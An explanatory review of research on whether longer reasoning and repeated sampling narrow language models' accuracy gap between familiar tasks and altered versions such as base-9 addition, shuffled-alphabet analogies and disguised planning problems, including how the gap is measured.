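# Whether more test-time compute closes the gap between familiar tasks and altered versions of them

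## Familiar tasks, altered tasks and computing at answer time

Language models learn to continue text by training on very large collections of it, and in the process they learn to answer questions, write code and solve problems. They often solve a task in its usual form but fail when someone changes a rule, symbol, fact or condition. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to the computation used to train it. More test-time compute often raises accuracy, but it could do so without narrowing the gap between the usual and altered forms of a task. A sum in an unusual number base is the simplest example of this gap.

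The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9. Addition in base 9 follows the procedure schoolchildren learn for base 10, except that a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten, because base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 is nine, which leaves 0 and carries 1. In the left-hand column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 is also nine, which again leaves 0 and carries 1, giving 100. Converting to base 10 confirms the result, since 27 in base 9 is two nines and seven (25), 62 is six nines and two (56), and 25 + 56 is 81, or nine nines.

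The base-10 sum is the default variant of the task, the familiar form that fills the training data, and the base-9 sum is an altered variant. Accuracy on the default variant minus accuracy on the altered one, in percentage points, is the gap, though other measures exist and can tell a different story. A model that answers 89 to the base-9 question commits a recitation error: it gives the answer that fits the default variant. (89 is not even a numeral in base 9, which has no digit 9.)

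A right answer in base 10 doesn't by itself show how the model got there. The model may have a general procedure for adding in columns, or it may have been trained on so many base-10 sums that it answers them by habit. The base-9 question distinguishes between the two, because a general procedure works in base 9 once one number is changed, while the habit doesn't. This inference assumes that the questions are about equally hard and that the model has understood what changed.

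### A paired test from 2023

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, turned this reasoning into a general test, and most later work on the gap follows their design. They write a task as a function *f*<sub>w</sub> from inputs to outputs, where *w* is the set of conditions under which the task is done. For addition, the input is the pair of numbers and *w* includes the base. Their test changes *w*, whereas earlier tests of generalisation kept *w* fixed and tried new inputs, which leaves open whether those inputs were already in the training data.

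They did this for eleven tasks: adding numbers, running programs, writing programs, finding the subject and verb of a sentence, drawing logical conclusions, locating objects in a room, drawing pictures with code, fingering chords, recalling notes from well-known melodies, judging chess openings, and completing a set in the card game SET. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. All four date from early 2023 and none was a reasoning model in today's sense, so the scores below illustrate what the design measures but don't indicate how well current models perform.

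Each altered task came with a comprehension check to test whether the model had understood the new conditions. The check was a much easier question whose answer also differed between the old and new conditions. For number bases, it was to name the number that follows a given one, which a model can do only if it knows where to carry. GPT-4 passed this check 90 per cent of the time in base 9. When prompted to reason in steps, it scored 38.6 per cent on two-digit sums in base 9, against 98.2 per cent in base 10. Misreading the instruction can explain little of that gap. Misreading is harder to rule out for the weaker models. PaLM-2 passed the base 9 check only about half the time, so its near-zero score on the sums reflects both misunderstanding of the base and errors in the addition.

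Wu and colleagues ran most tasks twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that included the phrase "Let's think step by step". The phrase makes a model write out intermediate steps, and in 2023 it was the usual way to make a model use more computation on an answer. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent, with the gaps calculated by subtraction.

| Task and alteration | Default / altered, plain prompt | Gap | Default / altered, step by step | Gap |
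|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, base 9 | 100.0 / 23.4 | 76.6 | 98.2 / 38.6 | 59.6 |
| Two-digit addition, base 8 | 100.0 / 82.3 | 17.7 | 98.2 / 60.2 | 38.0 |
| Running programs, lists counted from 1 | 58.4 / 18.6 | 39.8 | 73.5 / 24.8 | 48.7 |
| Logic, premises against common sense | 93.8 / 74.1 | 19.7 | 98.8 / 82.7 | 16.1 |
| Locating objects, compass directions altered (mean of six versions) | 79.0 / 30.3 | 48.7 | 98.0 / 25.5 | 72.5 |
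| Melody notes, unusual key | 48.2 / 20.4 | 27.8 | 64.3 / 44.9 | 19.4 |
| Chess openings, knights and bishops swapped | 73.8 / 50.0 | 23.8 | 87.8 / 53.6 | 34.2 |
| SET, rule for numbers inverted | 100.0 / 21.0 | 79.0 | 100.0 / 61.0 | 39.0 |

Written steps clearly narrowed the gap for base 9 and SET, but widened it for base 8, running programs, compass directions and chess. The results for logic and melodies are weak evidence, because the change in logic amounts to about three problems out of 81 and the default score for melodies rests on 56 questions. In chess and running programs, the altered score rose but the default score rose more, so both would look like successes if only the altered scores were reported.

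The compass task result is the hardest to reconcile with the expectation that written steps help. GPT-4 had to give coordinates for three objects in a room, first under a conventional system of directions and then with the directions swapped, rotated or shuffled. Step-by-step prompting raised its score under the conventional system to 98 per cent, the highest of any model, but its score also fell the most when the directions were altered, even though it could state the altered directions perfectly when asked. PaLM-2, which scored 84 per cent under the conventional system with the same prompt, lost only 18 points on average.

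A gap can also shrink mostly because accuracy on the familiar task falls. When GPT-4 was prompted to reason in steps, its accuracy at finding the main subject and verb fell from 88 to 76 per cent on ordinary English sentences, while its average over five scrambled word orders rose by only three points. This narrowed the gap from 22.4 to 7.4 points. Wu and colleagues offer two guesses about why accuracy can fall: the prompt may lead a model to treat an easy task as a hard one, or the model may have memorized the answers and make mistakes when it has to derive them.

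Worked examples helped more than the phrase did. With sixteen solved sums in the prompt, each showing its carries, GPT-4's base-9 accuracy rose from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent and the gap fell to 11.5 points. In base 8 the gap closed, with both variants at 99.9 per cent. Gaps of 13.0 and 11.2 points remained in bases 11 and 16, where a single example had at first made results worse, perhaps because these bases use letters as digits. Gains were slowing by the sixteenth example, and Wu and colleagues concluded that more examples were unlikely to remove the gap, at least in arithmetic, although sixteen had been enough to do so in base 8.

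Models that were more accurate on the default variants were usually more accurate on the altered ones, and harder versions of a task lowered both scores. When addition problems went from two-digit to four-digit numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 83.4 per cent in base 10 and from 38.6 to 14.6 per cent in base 9. Wu and colleagues interpret the correlation as a sign that some skill transfers, and they place reasoning and reciting on a continuum.

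Familiarity explains GPT-4's scores across number bases better than difficulty does. With the plain prompt, it scored 82.3 per cent in base 8 and 63.0 per cent in base 16, which are both common in computing, but 23.4 per cent in base 9 and 38.4 per cent in base 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarely used. Base-9 sums do have more digits on average than base-10 sums, and base 11 adds a digit to learn, but it is difficult to see why carrying in base 8 should be so much easier than carrying in base 9. It is more plausible that the altered task is harder for melodies, since a musician asked for a note in an unusual key may have to take the extra step of recalling it in the usual key before transposing it.

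People might also make mistakes in base 9 if they had to answer at once. Wu and colleagues suggest that humans are competent at altered tasks but may need ample time to reason and revise before they perform well. They concede that their own test may not have given the models enough compute to do the same. In 2023 they could do little more than add a phrase or some examples to the prompt. With reasoning models, experimenters can now vary test-time compute over a wide range.

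### Four kinds of alteration

Studies of the gap alter tasks in ways that make different demands. Switching to base 9 changes a rule, so the steps of the procedure come out differently. ThonPy, the fictional programming language behind the program-running results, also changes a rule. It is identical to Python except that it counts positions in a list from 1 instead of 0, so the item at position 4 of "qrstu" is "t", where Python gives "u". Studies still use number bases as a test. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) pairs base-10 sums with the same four alternatives, bases 8, 9, 11 and 16.

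Some altered tasks keep the same procedure but rename or swap the symbols, as when two of Python's built-in functions swap names in a program. A model can translate such a problem back into its familiar form, solve it, and translate the answer. If a logic problem about dogs has been rewritten to be about headphones, for example, the model can change "headphones" back to "dogs". Wu and colleagues warn that this shortcut may have inflated some of their scores on altered tasks.

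Another kind of altered task is a famous puzzle with one condition changed. In the original river-crossing puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds him and one of them, and the well-known solution takes seven crossings. If the boat holds him and all three, one crossing is enough, and a model that still describes seven is reciting the original solution. Altered puzzles like this are often easier than the originals, so difficulty doesn't explain the failure.

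Finally, the prompt may state premises that contradict what the model has memorised, and the model must work out what follows from them. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models of 7 and 3 billion parameters in this way. Accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent for the larger model and from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent for the smaller. In their written reasoning, the models fell back on remembered knowledge instead of using the new premises. To succeed at this kind of task, a model has to follow the prompt rather than its memory, which may require no new skill.

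Much of the literature calls all of these variants "counterfactual", which can be confused with the term used in the theory of causation. A causal counterfactual is a question about what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) breaks the reasoning into three steps. One of the paper's programs takes a visible number *x* and a hidden whole number *r* between 2 and 8. If *x* is 15 or less, it returns *r* − *x*. If *x* is larger, it returns *x* + *r* when *r* is below 5 and *r* × *x* otherwise. Suppose a run with *x* = 10 returned −4, and we want to know what it would have returned with *x* = 20. We first infer from the output that *r* was 6 (abduction), then set *x* to 20 while keeping *r* fixed (intervention), and then compute 6 × 20 = 120 (prediction).

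The prompt for a base-9 sum states every condition, so the solver can work forward without inferring anything hidden. Vashishtha and colleagues list the 2023 test among those that use the word "counterfactual" loosely, though they grant that many such studies never meant it in the causal sense. The distinction matters in practice, because they found that accuracy fell by 25 to 40 per cent, for models as capable as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, when they hid the value of *r* so that the models had to infer it. Results about altered variants therefore do not carry over to causal counterfactuals, or vice versa.

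### Longer reasoning and more samples

There are two basic ways to use more test-time compute. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, call them sequential, where later computations depend on earlier ones, and parallel, where they run independently. In practice, the sequential way mostly means longer reasoning. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. This training usually uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. The trace's length is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the reasoning budget is the amount of reasoning a user allows or requests. The parallel way is repeated sampling, in which the same model answers the same question several times from scratch.

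Users of commercial models set the budget mainly through effort levels. OpenAI's developer documentation lists seven, from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" up to "max", though a given model may not support all of them. An effort level doesn't fix the number of tokens, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. At any one level, models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. An experiment that compares base 10 with base 9 at "high" effort may therefore give the two questions different amounts of computation, which can be seen only in the token counts.

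A token limit is firmer, but in OpenAI's interface it covers both the reasoning and the visible answer, so a model that reaches it while still reasoning returns no answer. If altered questions draw longer traces, a tight limit will cut them off more often, and part of the measured gap will come from unfinished answers. Researchers who run open models themselves can avoid this by forcing an answer at the limit. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) does this by adding a marker that closes the reasoning, followed by the words "Final Answer:", so that the model has to answer from what it has written so far.

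The technique, which Muennighoff and colleagues named budget forcing, can also lengthen a trace. They suppress the closing marker whenever the model would produce it and append the word "Wait", after which the model carries on. In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop; after "Wait" it rereads the question, counts again and finds three. On thirty problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, forcing raised their model's accuracy from 50 to 57 per cent, which is two more problems solved. The gains flattened out by the sixth "Wait", and too many could send the model into repetitive loops. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) uses the method to fix an exact length, appending "Wait" until the trace reaches a set number of tokens. Another option is to ask for a length in the prompt, but the model may not comply.

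Forcing a model to keep reasoning by adding a cue such as "Wait" is rather artificial. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) points out that the cue prompts reflection without explicit feedback, so it carries no information about whether the first answer was wrong. *Budget Internalization* (2026) used "Wait" to extend the reasoning of a small model that had learned to reason within about 4,000 tokens. The model spent more tokens, but its accuracy did not start rising with length again. If forcing leaves the gap between familiar and altered tasks unchanged in an experiment, the forcing method itself may be the reason.

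A model can also reason for longer by criticising and rewriting whole answers. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, followed such chains of revision on mathematics and game problems. Within four rounds, 53.8 per cent of the chains settled into a set of answers that the method was then unlikely to leave, whether or not those answers were correct. The study did not test altered variants, but a recited answer seems likely to persist in the same way, since the habit that produced it is still there when the model rereads its work.

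Repeated sampling requires only a chosen number of samples and a rule for choosing among them, such as a majority vote. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calls it the most common form of test-time scaling, while *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes longer reasoning as the dominant form. The weakness of repeated sampling is that every sample comes from the same model, with the same tendencies. Once the easy problems are solved, each further problem often takes exponentially more samples, as Rance and colleagues note.

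The 2023 data include a small test of this. GPT-4's gap between writing programs in Python and in ThonPy fell from 42.0 points with a single attempt to 28.4 points when one success in ten attempts was enough. But its Python score with ten attempts was 93.3 per cent, which had little room to rise.

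## How a gap is measured and when extra steps should shrink it

GPT-4's Python score was already so high with ten attempts that almost any further improvement would have narrowed the gap with ThonPy in percentage points. Other ways of measuring the gap might have shown no narrowing from the same scores, so whether the gap closed depends partly on the measure.

Longer reasoning can shrink the difference in accuracy between two variants of a task while increasing the ratio of their error rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it raises a model's accuracy from 90 to 96 per cent on the default variant and from 50 to 75 per cent on the altered one. The difference in accuracy falls by nearly half, from 40 points to 21. But the error rate falls from 10 to 4 per cent on the default variant and from 50 to 25 per cent on the altered one, so the model goes from making 5 times as many mistakes on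 the altered variant to making 6.25 times as many.

A third measure uses odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. The default odds go from 9 to 24 and the altered odds from 1 to 3, so both improve by a factor of about three. Statisticians usually take the natural logarithm of the odds and subtract. The difference in log-odds is ln 9 − ln 1 = 2.20 before and ln 24 − ln 3 = 2.08 after, which is hardly a change. (The ratio of the two accuracies, which a chess study discussed later uses, rises from 0.56 to 0.78.)

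The measures disagree because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent. If a model's odds of success on the altered variant are always one ninth of its odds on the default, the gap in log-odds is constant. But as its default accuracy rises through 50, 75, 90 and 99 per cent, its altered accuracy is 10, 25, 50 and 92 per cent. The gap in percentage points therefore widens from 40 to 50, then shrinks to 40 and finally to 7. This ceiling effect is strongest on the easy default tasks that many of these experiments use.

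Percentage points are still the natural unit for showing how many more questions a model will get wrong once the task changes. Log-odds are better for comparing budgets, but they are infinite at 0 or 100 per cent, and GPT-4 scored exactly 100 per cent on the default version of SET. Reporting accuracy on both versions of a task at every budget lets readers calculate either measure.

Sampling error is a separate problem because the change in the gap is calculated from four accuracies, each with its own uncertainty. A study may give a confidence interval for each accuracy, but the uncertainty in the change combines all four. An accuracy *p* measured on *n* questions has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and if the four sets of answers are independent, the variance of the change in the gap is the sum of the four variances. With 100 questions per score in the worked case, the 19-point narrowing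 has a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 34 points. With 50 questions per score, the interval is about −2 to 40 points, which includes zero. Asking the same questions at both budgets and analysing the changes question by question can reduce this uncertainty.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave GPT-4 and human participants 18 puzzles that involved choosing which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. They then paraphrased the correct story so that its sentences no longer matched those of the third story one by one. GPT-4's correct answers fell from 31 to 26 out of 36, and the participants' fell from 564 to 503 out of 720, so GPT-4 lost 5.4 percentage points more than people did. Treating all the answers as independent gives an interval of about −14 to 24 points around that difference. Lewis and Mitchell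 caution that 18 stories are too few to settle whether the difference is real.

### Slips and wrong starts

Whether longer reasoning should shrink a gap depends on why the model fails. Two toy models with invented numbers illustrate this by giving different predictions.

In the first case, the altered task takes more steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and any error makes the answer wrong, then accuracy on a task of *n* steps is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. At 98 per cent per step, the model gets a default task of 5 steps right 90 per cent of the time and an altered task of 20 steps right 67 per cent of the time. If reasoning for longer and checking its work raises its success rate to 99.5 per cent per step, accuracy rises to 98 and 90 per cent, and the gap falls from 24 points to 7. The altered task gains more because it has more steps at which the model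 can make an error.

Even this model doesn't always predict narrowing. For tasks of 5 and 20 steps, the gap is widest when each step succeeds about 91 per cent of the time. If a weak model improved from 80 to 91 per cent per step, its gap would grow from 32 to 47 points, because its success rate would rise more on the short task than on the long one. By raising per-step success, more reasoning could therefore widen the gap for a weak model and narrow it for a strong one.

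The constant success rate is also doubtful. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash replace every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, and plotted accuracy against the string's length, *N*. A constant rate would make accuracy fall as e<sup>−*aN*</sup>. One of the curves it fitted is e<sup>−*aN*−*bN*²</sup>, in which a positive *b* makes each additional letter riskier than the one before. If the error rate rises this way on long tasks, an altered task with many steps starts with a larger gap, and a longer trace may introduce new errors.

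In the second model, a share *q* of reasoning traces uses the default rule from the start, for instance by carrying at ten in a base-9 sum, and follows it to the end. Accuracy on the altered task then cannot exceed 1 − *q*, except when both rules happen to give the same answer, as with 12 + 34, which is 46 in both bases. Suppose that *q* is 30 per cent, both variants take 5 steps, and better checking raises default accuracy from 90 to 98 per cent. Altered accuracy rises only from 63 to 68 per cent, because the traces that started with the wrong rule now carry it out more reliably. The gap is *q* × *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, so it grows from 27 to 29 points and approaches 30 as the steps become perfect.

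| Illustration | Default / altered, before | Default / altered, after | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked case | 90 / 50 | 96 / 75 | 40 → 21 | 5.0 → 6.25 | 2.20 → 2.08 |
| More steps | 90 / 67 | 98 / 90 | 24 → 7 | 3.5 → 3.9 | 1.54 → 1.42 |
| Wrong start | 90 / 63 | 98 / 68 | 27 → 29 | 3.8 → 12.8 | 1.70 → 2.91 |

When the altered task only has more steps, the ratio of error rates rises slightly even though longer reasoning helps as much as it can. The ratio approaches 4 because a task with four times as many steps has about four times as many chances for a rare slip. A rising error ratio is therefore weak evidence that reasoning didn't help. With wrong starts, all three measures get worse together.

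Longer reasoning can overcome a wrong start only if the trace returns to the choice of rule. If half of the wrong-start traces revisited that choice and corrected it, the ceiling on altered accuracy would rise from 70 to 85 per cent, and the gap would fall to about 15 points. Using the extra tokens to recheck the arithmetic does nothing for these traces, but using them to reread the question might help. The two models also predict different mistakes, since slips should scatter over many wrong answers, while a wrong start should produce a recitation error. The river-crossing puzzle with the bigger boat fits the second model better, because the first would predict a higher score on the shorter version.

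### The shuffled alphabet

Researchers disagree about whether models fail altered letter-string analogies because the problems are unfamiliar or because they are harder. In a typical problem, *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, and the solver must work out what *i j k l* should change to. Most people answer *i j k m*. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 beat university students on most problems of this kind, and they concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy. Their critics then shuffled the alphabet and gave the new order in the prompt for the solver to use. If the order begins *x y l k w b f z t n j r q* and *x y l k* changes to *x y l w*, then *t n j r* should change to *t n j q*.

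In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet out of place, with 420 problems at each level and another 420 in the ordinary alphabet. They also replaced the letters with symbols in 40 problems. Across all the alphabets, people got 75.3 per cent right, GPT-3 48.8 per cent and GPT-4 45.2 per cent. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the GPT models did worse when letters were moved and much worse again with symbols. Lewis and Mitchell conclude that the models' skill at analogies is less general than people's. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar decline for Meta's Llama-3.1 70B as the alphabet departs further from the memorised one.

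Their later experiments include a floor effect, the reverse of the ceiling. When the target string also differed from the example in three further ways, such as having doubled letters or running backwards, people scored 26.0 per cent and GPT-4 19.5 per cent, and neither did much worse with a shuffled alphabet. Accuracy was already too low to fall much further, so the small gap is not evidence of general reasoning.

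Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) reply in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled problems also require counting. They argue that a solver has to convert letters into list positions to work out how far apart they are in a new alphabet, and that language models count badly. When they asked GPT-4 for the interval between two letters no more than two places apart, it was right only 10.8 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing within that range. They then tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to look up the positions without being told to, and its accuracy on the analogies was statistically indistinguishable from people's. GPT-4 without code scored 21.7 per cent, and the code version scored 22.5 per cent when told not to use code, so the gain came from using code.

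Webb and colleagues also tested extra steps more directly by letting GPT-4 reason in writing before it answered. Its accuracy improved but remained clearly below that of both people and GPT-4 with code. This result is compatible with the step model, because writing out a step that fails most of the time may not make it reliable enough, whereas a program that looks up a position is almost never wrong. Reasoning models have had far more training in long written reasoning than the GPT-4 of 2024, so the size of its shortfall is weak evidence about them.

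"Roughly human" accuracy was also well short of perfect. In the preprint of the same paper, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) report that GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 problems when the letters moved one place and 30 of 60 when they moved two. It did best where letter positions help most, solving 19 of 20 problems that replaced the last letter with a later one, but it solved none of the 20 that required it to repair a faulty sequence. Sixteen of those 20 failures followed a different but valid rule. Webb and colleagues describe the overall pattern across problem types as reasonably close to people's.

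GPT-4 could run code on ten problems that extended a sequence by a letter two places on, but it failed nine of them. In those nine, it assumed the interval was one instead of using code to find it. It did use code to find the interval in the problem it solved, which supports the counting explanation well. The failures also resemble a wrong start, since an interval of one is the familiar case and the code that followed could not correct the assumption.

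Lewis and Mitchell deny that the problems require counting. A solver doesn't need to know that *b* is the sixth letter of the new alphabet, only which letter comes next. GPT-4 named the following letter correctly 100 per cent of the time and the preceding one 97 per cent of the time, even when the alphabet had been reordered. They add that the inventors of letter-string problems meant to exclude arithmetic on letter positions. Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve unfamiliar problems by translating them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 devised the translation by itself. They limit their claim to analogies and allow that models may depend on something like retrieval elsewhere, for example in logic. Lewis and Mitchell also narrowed their title to *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* for the published version (2025).

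GPT-4 scored near-perfectly at naming the next letter and very low at measuring an interval, but these are different skills, so the results are consistent. For problems with an interval of one, naming the next letter should be enough to apply the rule, which favours Lewis and Mitchell's view. The case that solvers need to count is stronger for an interval of two, though they could also take the next letter twice.

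In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) measured the helper skill separately. They gave the same analogies in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols to adults, children aged seven to nine, and four language models. Adults scored 88, 91 and 89 per cent, and children 62, 66 and 67. GPT-4o fell from 85 to 63 to 48 per cent, and Claude 3.5 from 68 to 62 to 46. Yet Claude 3.5 was about equally good in all three lists at the helper skill, which was finding letters one or two places before or after a given one. Its trouble with symbols must therefore come from something else, perhaps from combining that skill with the rest of the problem. However, the models had only ten tokens for each answer, which left no room for written reasoning, so the study doesn't show whether extra steps would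 have helped.

The usual evidence that an altered task isn't harder is that people score about as well on it as on the original. Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, relied on such evidence after Webb objected that their version would be much harder for people too. They had shuffled the alphabet and widened the interval from one letter to two. GPT-3 scored below 10 per cent on four of the six problem types, while 121 students still scored high. But in the Webb preprint, people did significantly worse with the wider interval, so the added difficulty isn't unique to language models. GPT-3 also did worse on most problem types when Hodel and West widened the interval in the ordinary alphabet. Part of its drop therefore isn't due to the shuffling, although two-letter jumps may also be rarer in training data.

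Human scores alone can't show what holds a model back, because a step that is trivial for people may be hard for a model. Giving the model the missing skill, as Webb and colleagues did, is a better test. But they compared GPT-4's score on the shuffled alphabet with people's scores, not with its own score on the ordinary alphabet. Code might also have raised the ordinary score, so their result shows that accuracy on the altered task rose a great deal, but not how much of the gap closed.

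Counting letter positions cannot explain every gap of this kind. Lewis and Mitchell also used grids of digits, which require no such counting. The solver must infer a pattern and fill in a blank, normally at the bottom right. When the blank was moved to random positions, people's accuracy rose from 71.5 to 77.1 per cent, but GPT-4's fell from 81.0 to 47.7 per cent. GPT-4 could still find the blank, locating it correctly in all nine trials of a separate check. Replacing the digits with symbols lowered its accuracy by less than two points. Moving the blank may make the task harder for a model that writes from left to right, since it must then infer the pattern from what comes after the blank as well as before it.

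The same confound affects tests of reasoning models. In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini on pattern puzzles modelled on a nonverbal intelligence test. It solved 86.6 per cent of the original set and 17.0 per cent of a version with longer patterns, a wider range of values and simulated uncertainty about what the puzzle shows. It used 3.4 times as many reasoning tokens on the harder version. A task with many more steps could cause a fall that large even if the model was not reciting memorised solutions. Isolating the effect of unfamiliarity would require comparison puzzles that are just as long and uncertain but keep a familiar form.

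## Reasoning models against ordinary models when rules or symbols are replaced

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the solver moves each letter back. A shift of 13 is common in internet text and a shift of 12 is rare, but both take the same amount of work to decode. Comparing them therefore avoids the problem of altered tasks that are also longer than the originals.

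McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1-preview, the first version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, shortly after its release in September 2024. They tested it on this pair and four others, including forming acronyms from the first or second letter of each word and sorting words in alphabetical or reverse order. Five ordinary models in their earlier experiments had done much worse on the rare version of at least some tasks, but o1-preview scored about the same on both versions of every task. For example, its accuracy on acronyms was 100 per cent with first letters and 99.9 per cent with second letters.

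McCoy and colleagues suspected a ceiling effect, so they made two of the tasks harder. In the new sorting task, every word began with *i*, so the model had to compare later letters. o1-preview did substantially better at sorting these words into alphabetical order than into reverse order. For the ciphers, they varied how probable the decoded message was as English text. Accuracy was similar for the two shifts when the message was highly probable, but higher for the common shift when the message was less probable. The gap had closed on the original tasks at least partly because those tasks were easy.

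Accuracy also depended on the probability of the answer when the rule stayed the same. On shift ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model may drift towards probable text as it writes its reasoning, or that it may favour lines of reasoning that lead to plausible answers. Both biases would operate within the reasoning, so a longer trace would not necessarily remove them.

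OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported its length in tokens. The model used far more tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than on the familiar ones, but about the same number on both versions of the other three tasks. Its accuracy on acronyms was almost perfect for both versions, so they differed only in token count.

### Planning with disguised names

Planning problems allow a stricter comparison, because when every name is changed, the solution keeps the same steps under the new names. In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words, which the prompt defines. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, compared models on 600 problems of each kind from PlanBench, a set of planning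 tests they created in 2022. The problems had three to five blocks and needed at most 16 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved without a worked example in the prompt.

| Model | Plain names | Disguised names | Gap in points | Cost per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 | $0.65 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.3 | 0.0 | 59.3 | $1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6 | 0.8 | 61.8 | not given |
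| o1-mini | 56.6 | 19.1 | 37.5 | $3.69 |
| o1-preview | 97.8 | 52.8 | 45.0 | $42.12 |

No ordinary model reached 5 per cent on the disguised problems, even with a worked example. o1-preview solved 52.8 per cent, but its gap between plain and disguised problems was wider in percentage points than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o had solved only about a third of the plain problems, so its score could not fall by more than that. Valmeekam and colleagues guess that OpenAI built o1 on a modified GPT-4o. If they are right, the extra training and reasoning raised the score on the disguised problems from zero but widened the gap by about ten points. Measured in log-odds, the gap was smaller for o1-preview (3.7) than for Llama (5.3), the best ordinary model on the plain problems.

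One way to solve a disguised problem is to translate it back into blocks. When Valmeekam and colleagues put the translation in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose only to 10 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent on the plain problems. Working out what the names stood for was therefore only part of GPT-4's difficulty, because it also had to keep applying the translation while it planned.

o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds on a plain problem and 83 seconds on a disguised one. A further version used completely random strings as names, in case the original disguise had appeared in training data. On this version the model took 111 seconds, and its accuracy fell to 37.3 per cent. The prompt had also switched to a formal planning language, so the new names may not account for the whole fall. With a worked example in the prompt, o1-preview also declared 11.5 per cent of the solvable random-string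 problems impossible, an error it never made on the plain ones.

Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had capped o1-preview's reasoning, because its token counts levelled off on harder problems. Without a cap, the extra time might have helped more. But even on the familiar version, o1-preview's accuracy fell to 23.6 per cent on 110 problems that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems in each version, taking about a quarter of a second per problem.

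Later reasoning models have done much better on much larger problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) gave models 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), running an elevator and coordinating planetary rovers. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks. In an obfuscated version of the tasks, random strings replaced the name of every action, relation and object. Conventional planners perform identically on both versions because they ignore what the names mean, which confirms that the altered tasks are no harder in themselves.

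Each model had one attempt at each task and no tools, and a program checked the plans. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each model solved and the gaps calculated from those counts. GPT-4.1 is an ordinary model and the other five are reasoning models.

| Model | Standard | Obfuscated | Gap in points | Share of standard score lost | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 5.6 | 100% | infinite |
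| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 17.8 | 41% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 14.7 | 26% | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 5.3 | 12% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 8.3 | 13% | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 3.9 | 6% | 0.17 |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost the same gap in percentage points for opposite reasons. GPT-4.1 solved few tasks in the first place and lost them all, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro kept most of what it could do. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the gap in points nearly triples while the share of the standard score lost falls from all of it to about a quarter. The second measure describes the change better, since a model that fails nearly everything has almost no gap to show. (GPT-3.5, which solved nothing in either version, had no gap at all.)

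The reasoning models also differ greatly from one another. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved about the same number of standard tasks, but when the names were obfuscated, R1 solved 64 fewer and Gemini only 19 fewer. Reasoning at length before answering therefore doesn't alone make a model robust to new names.

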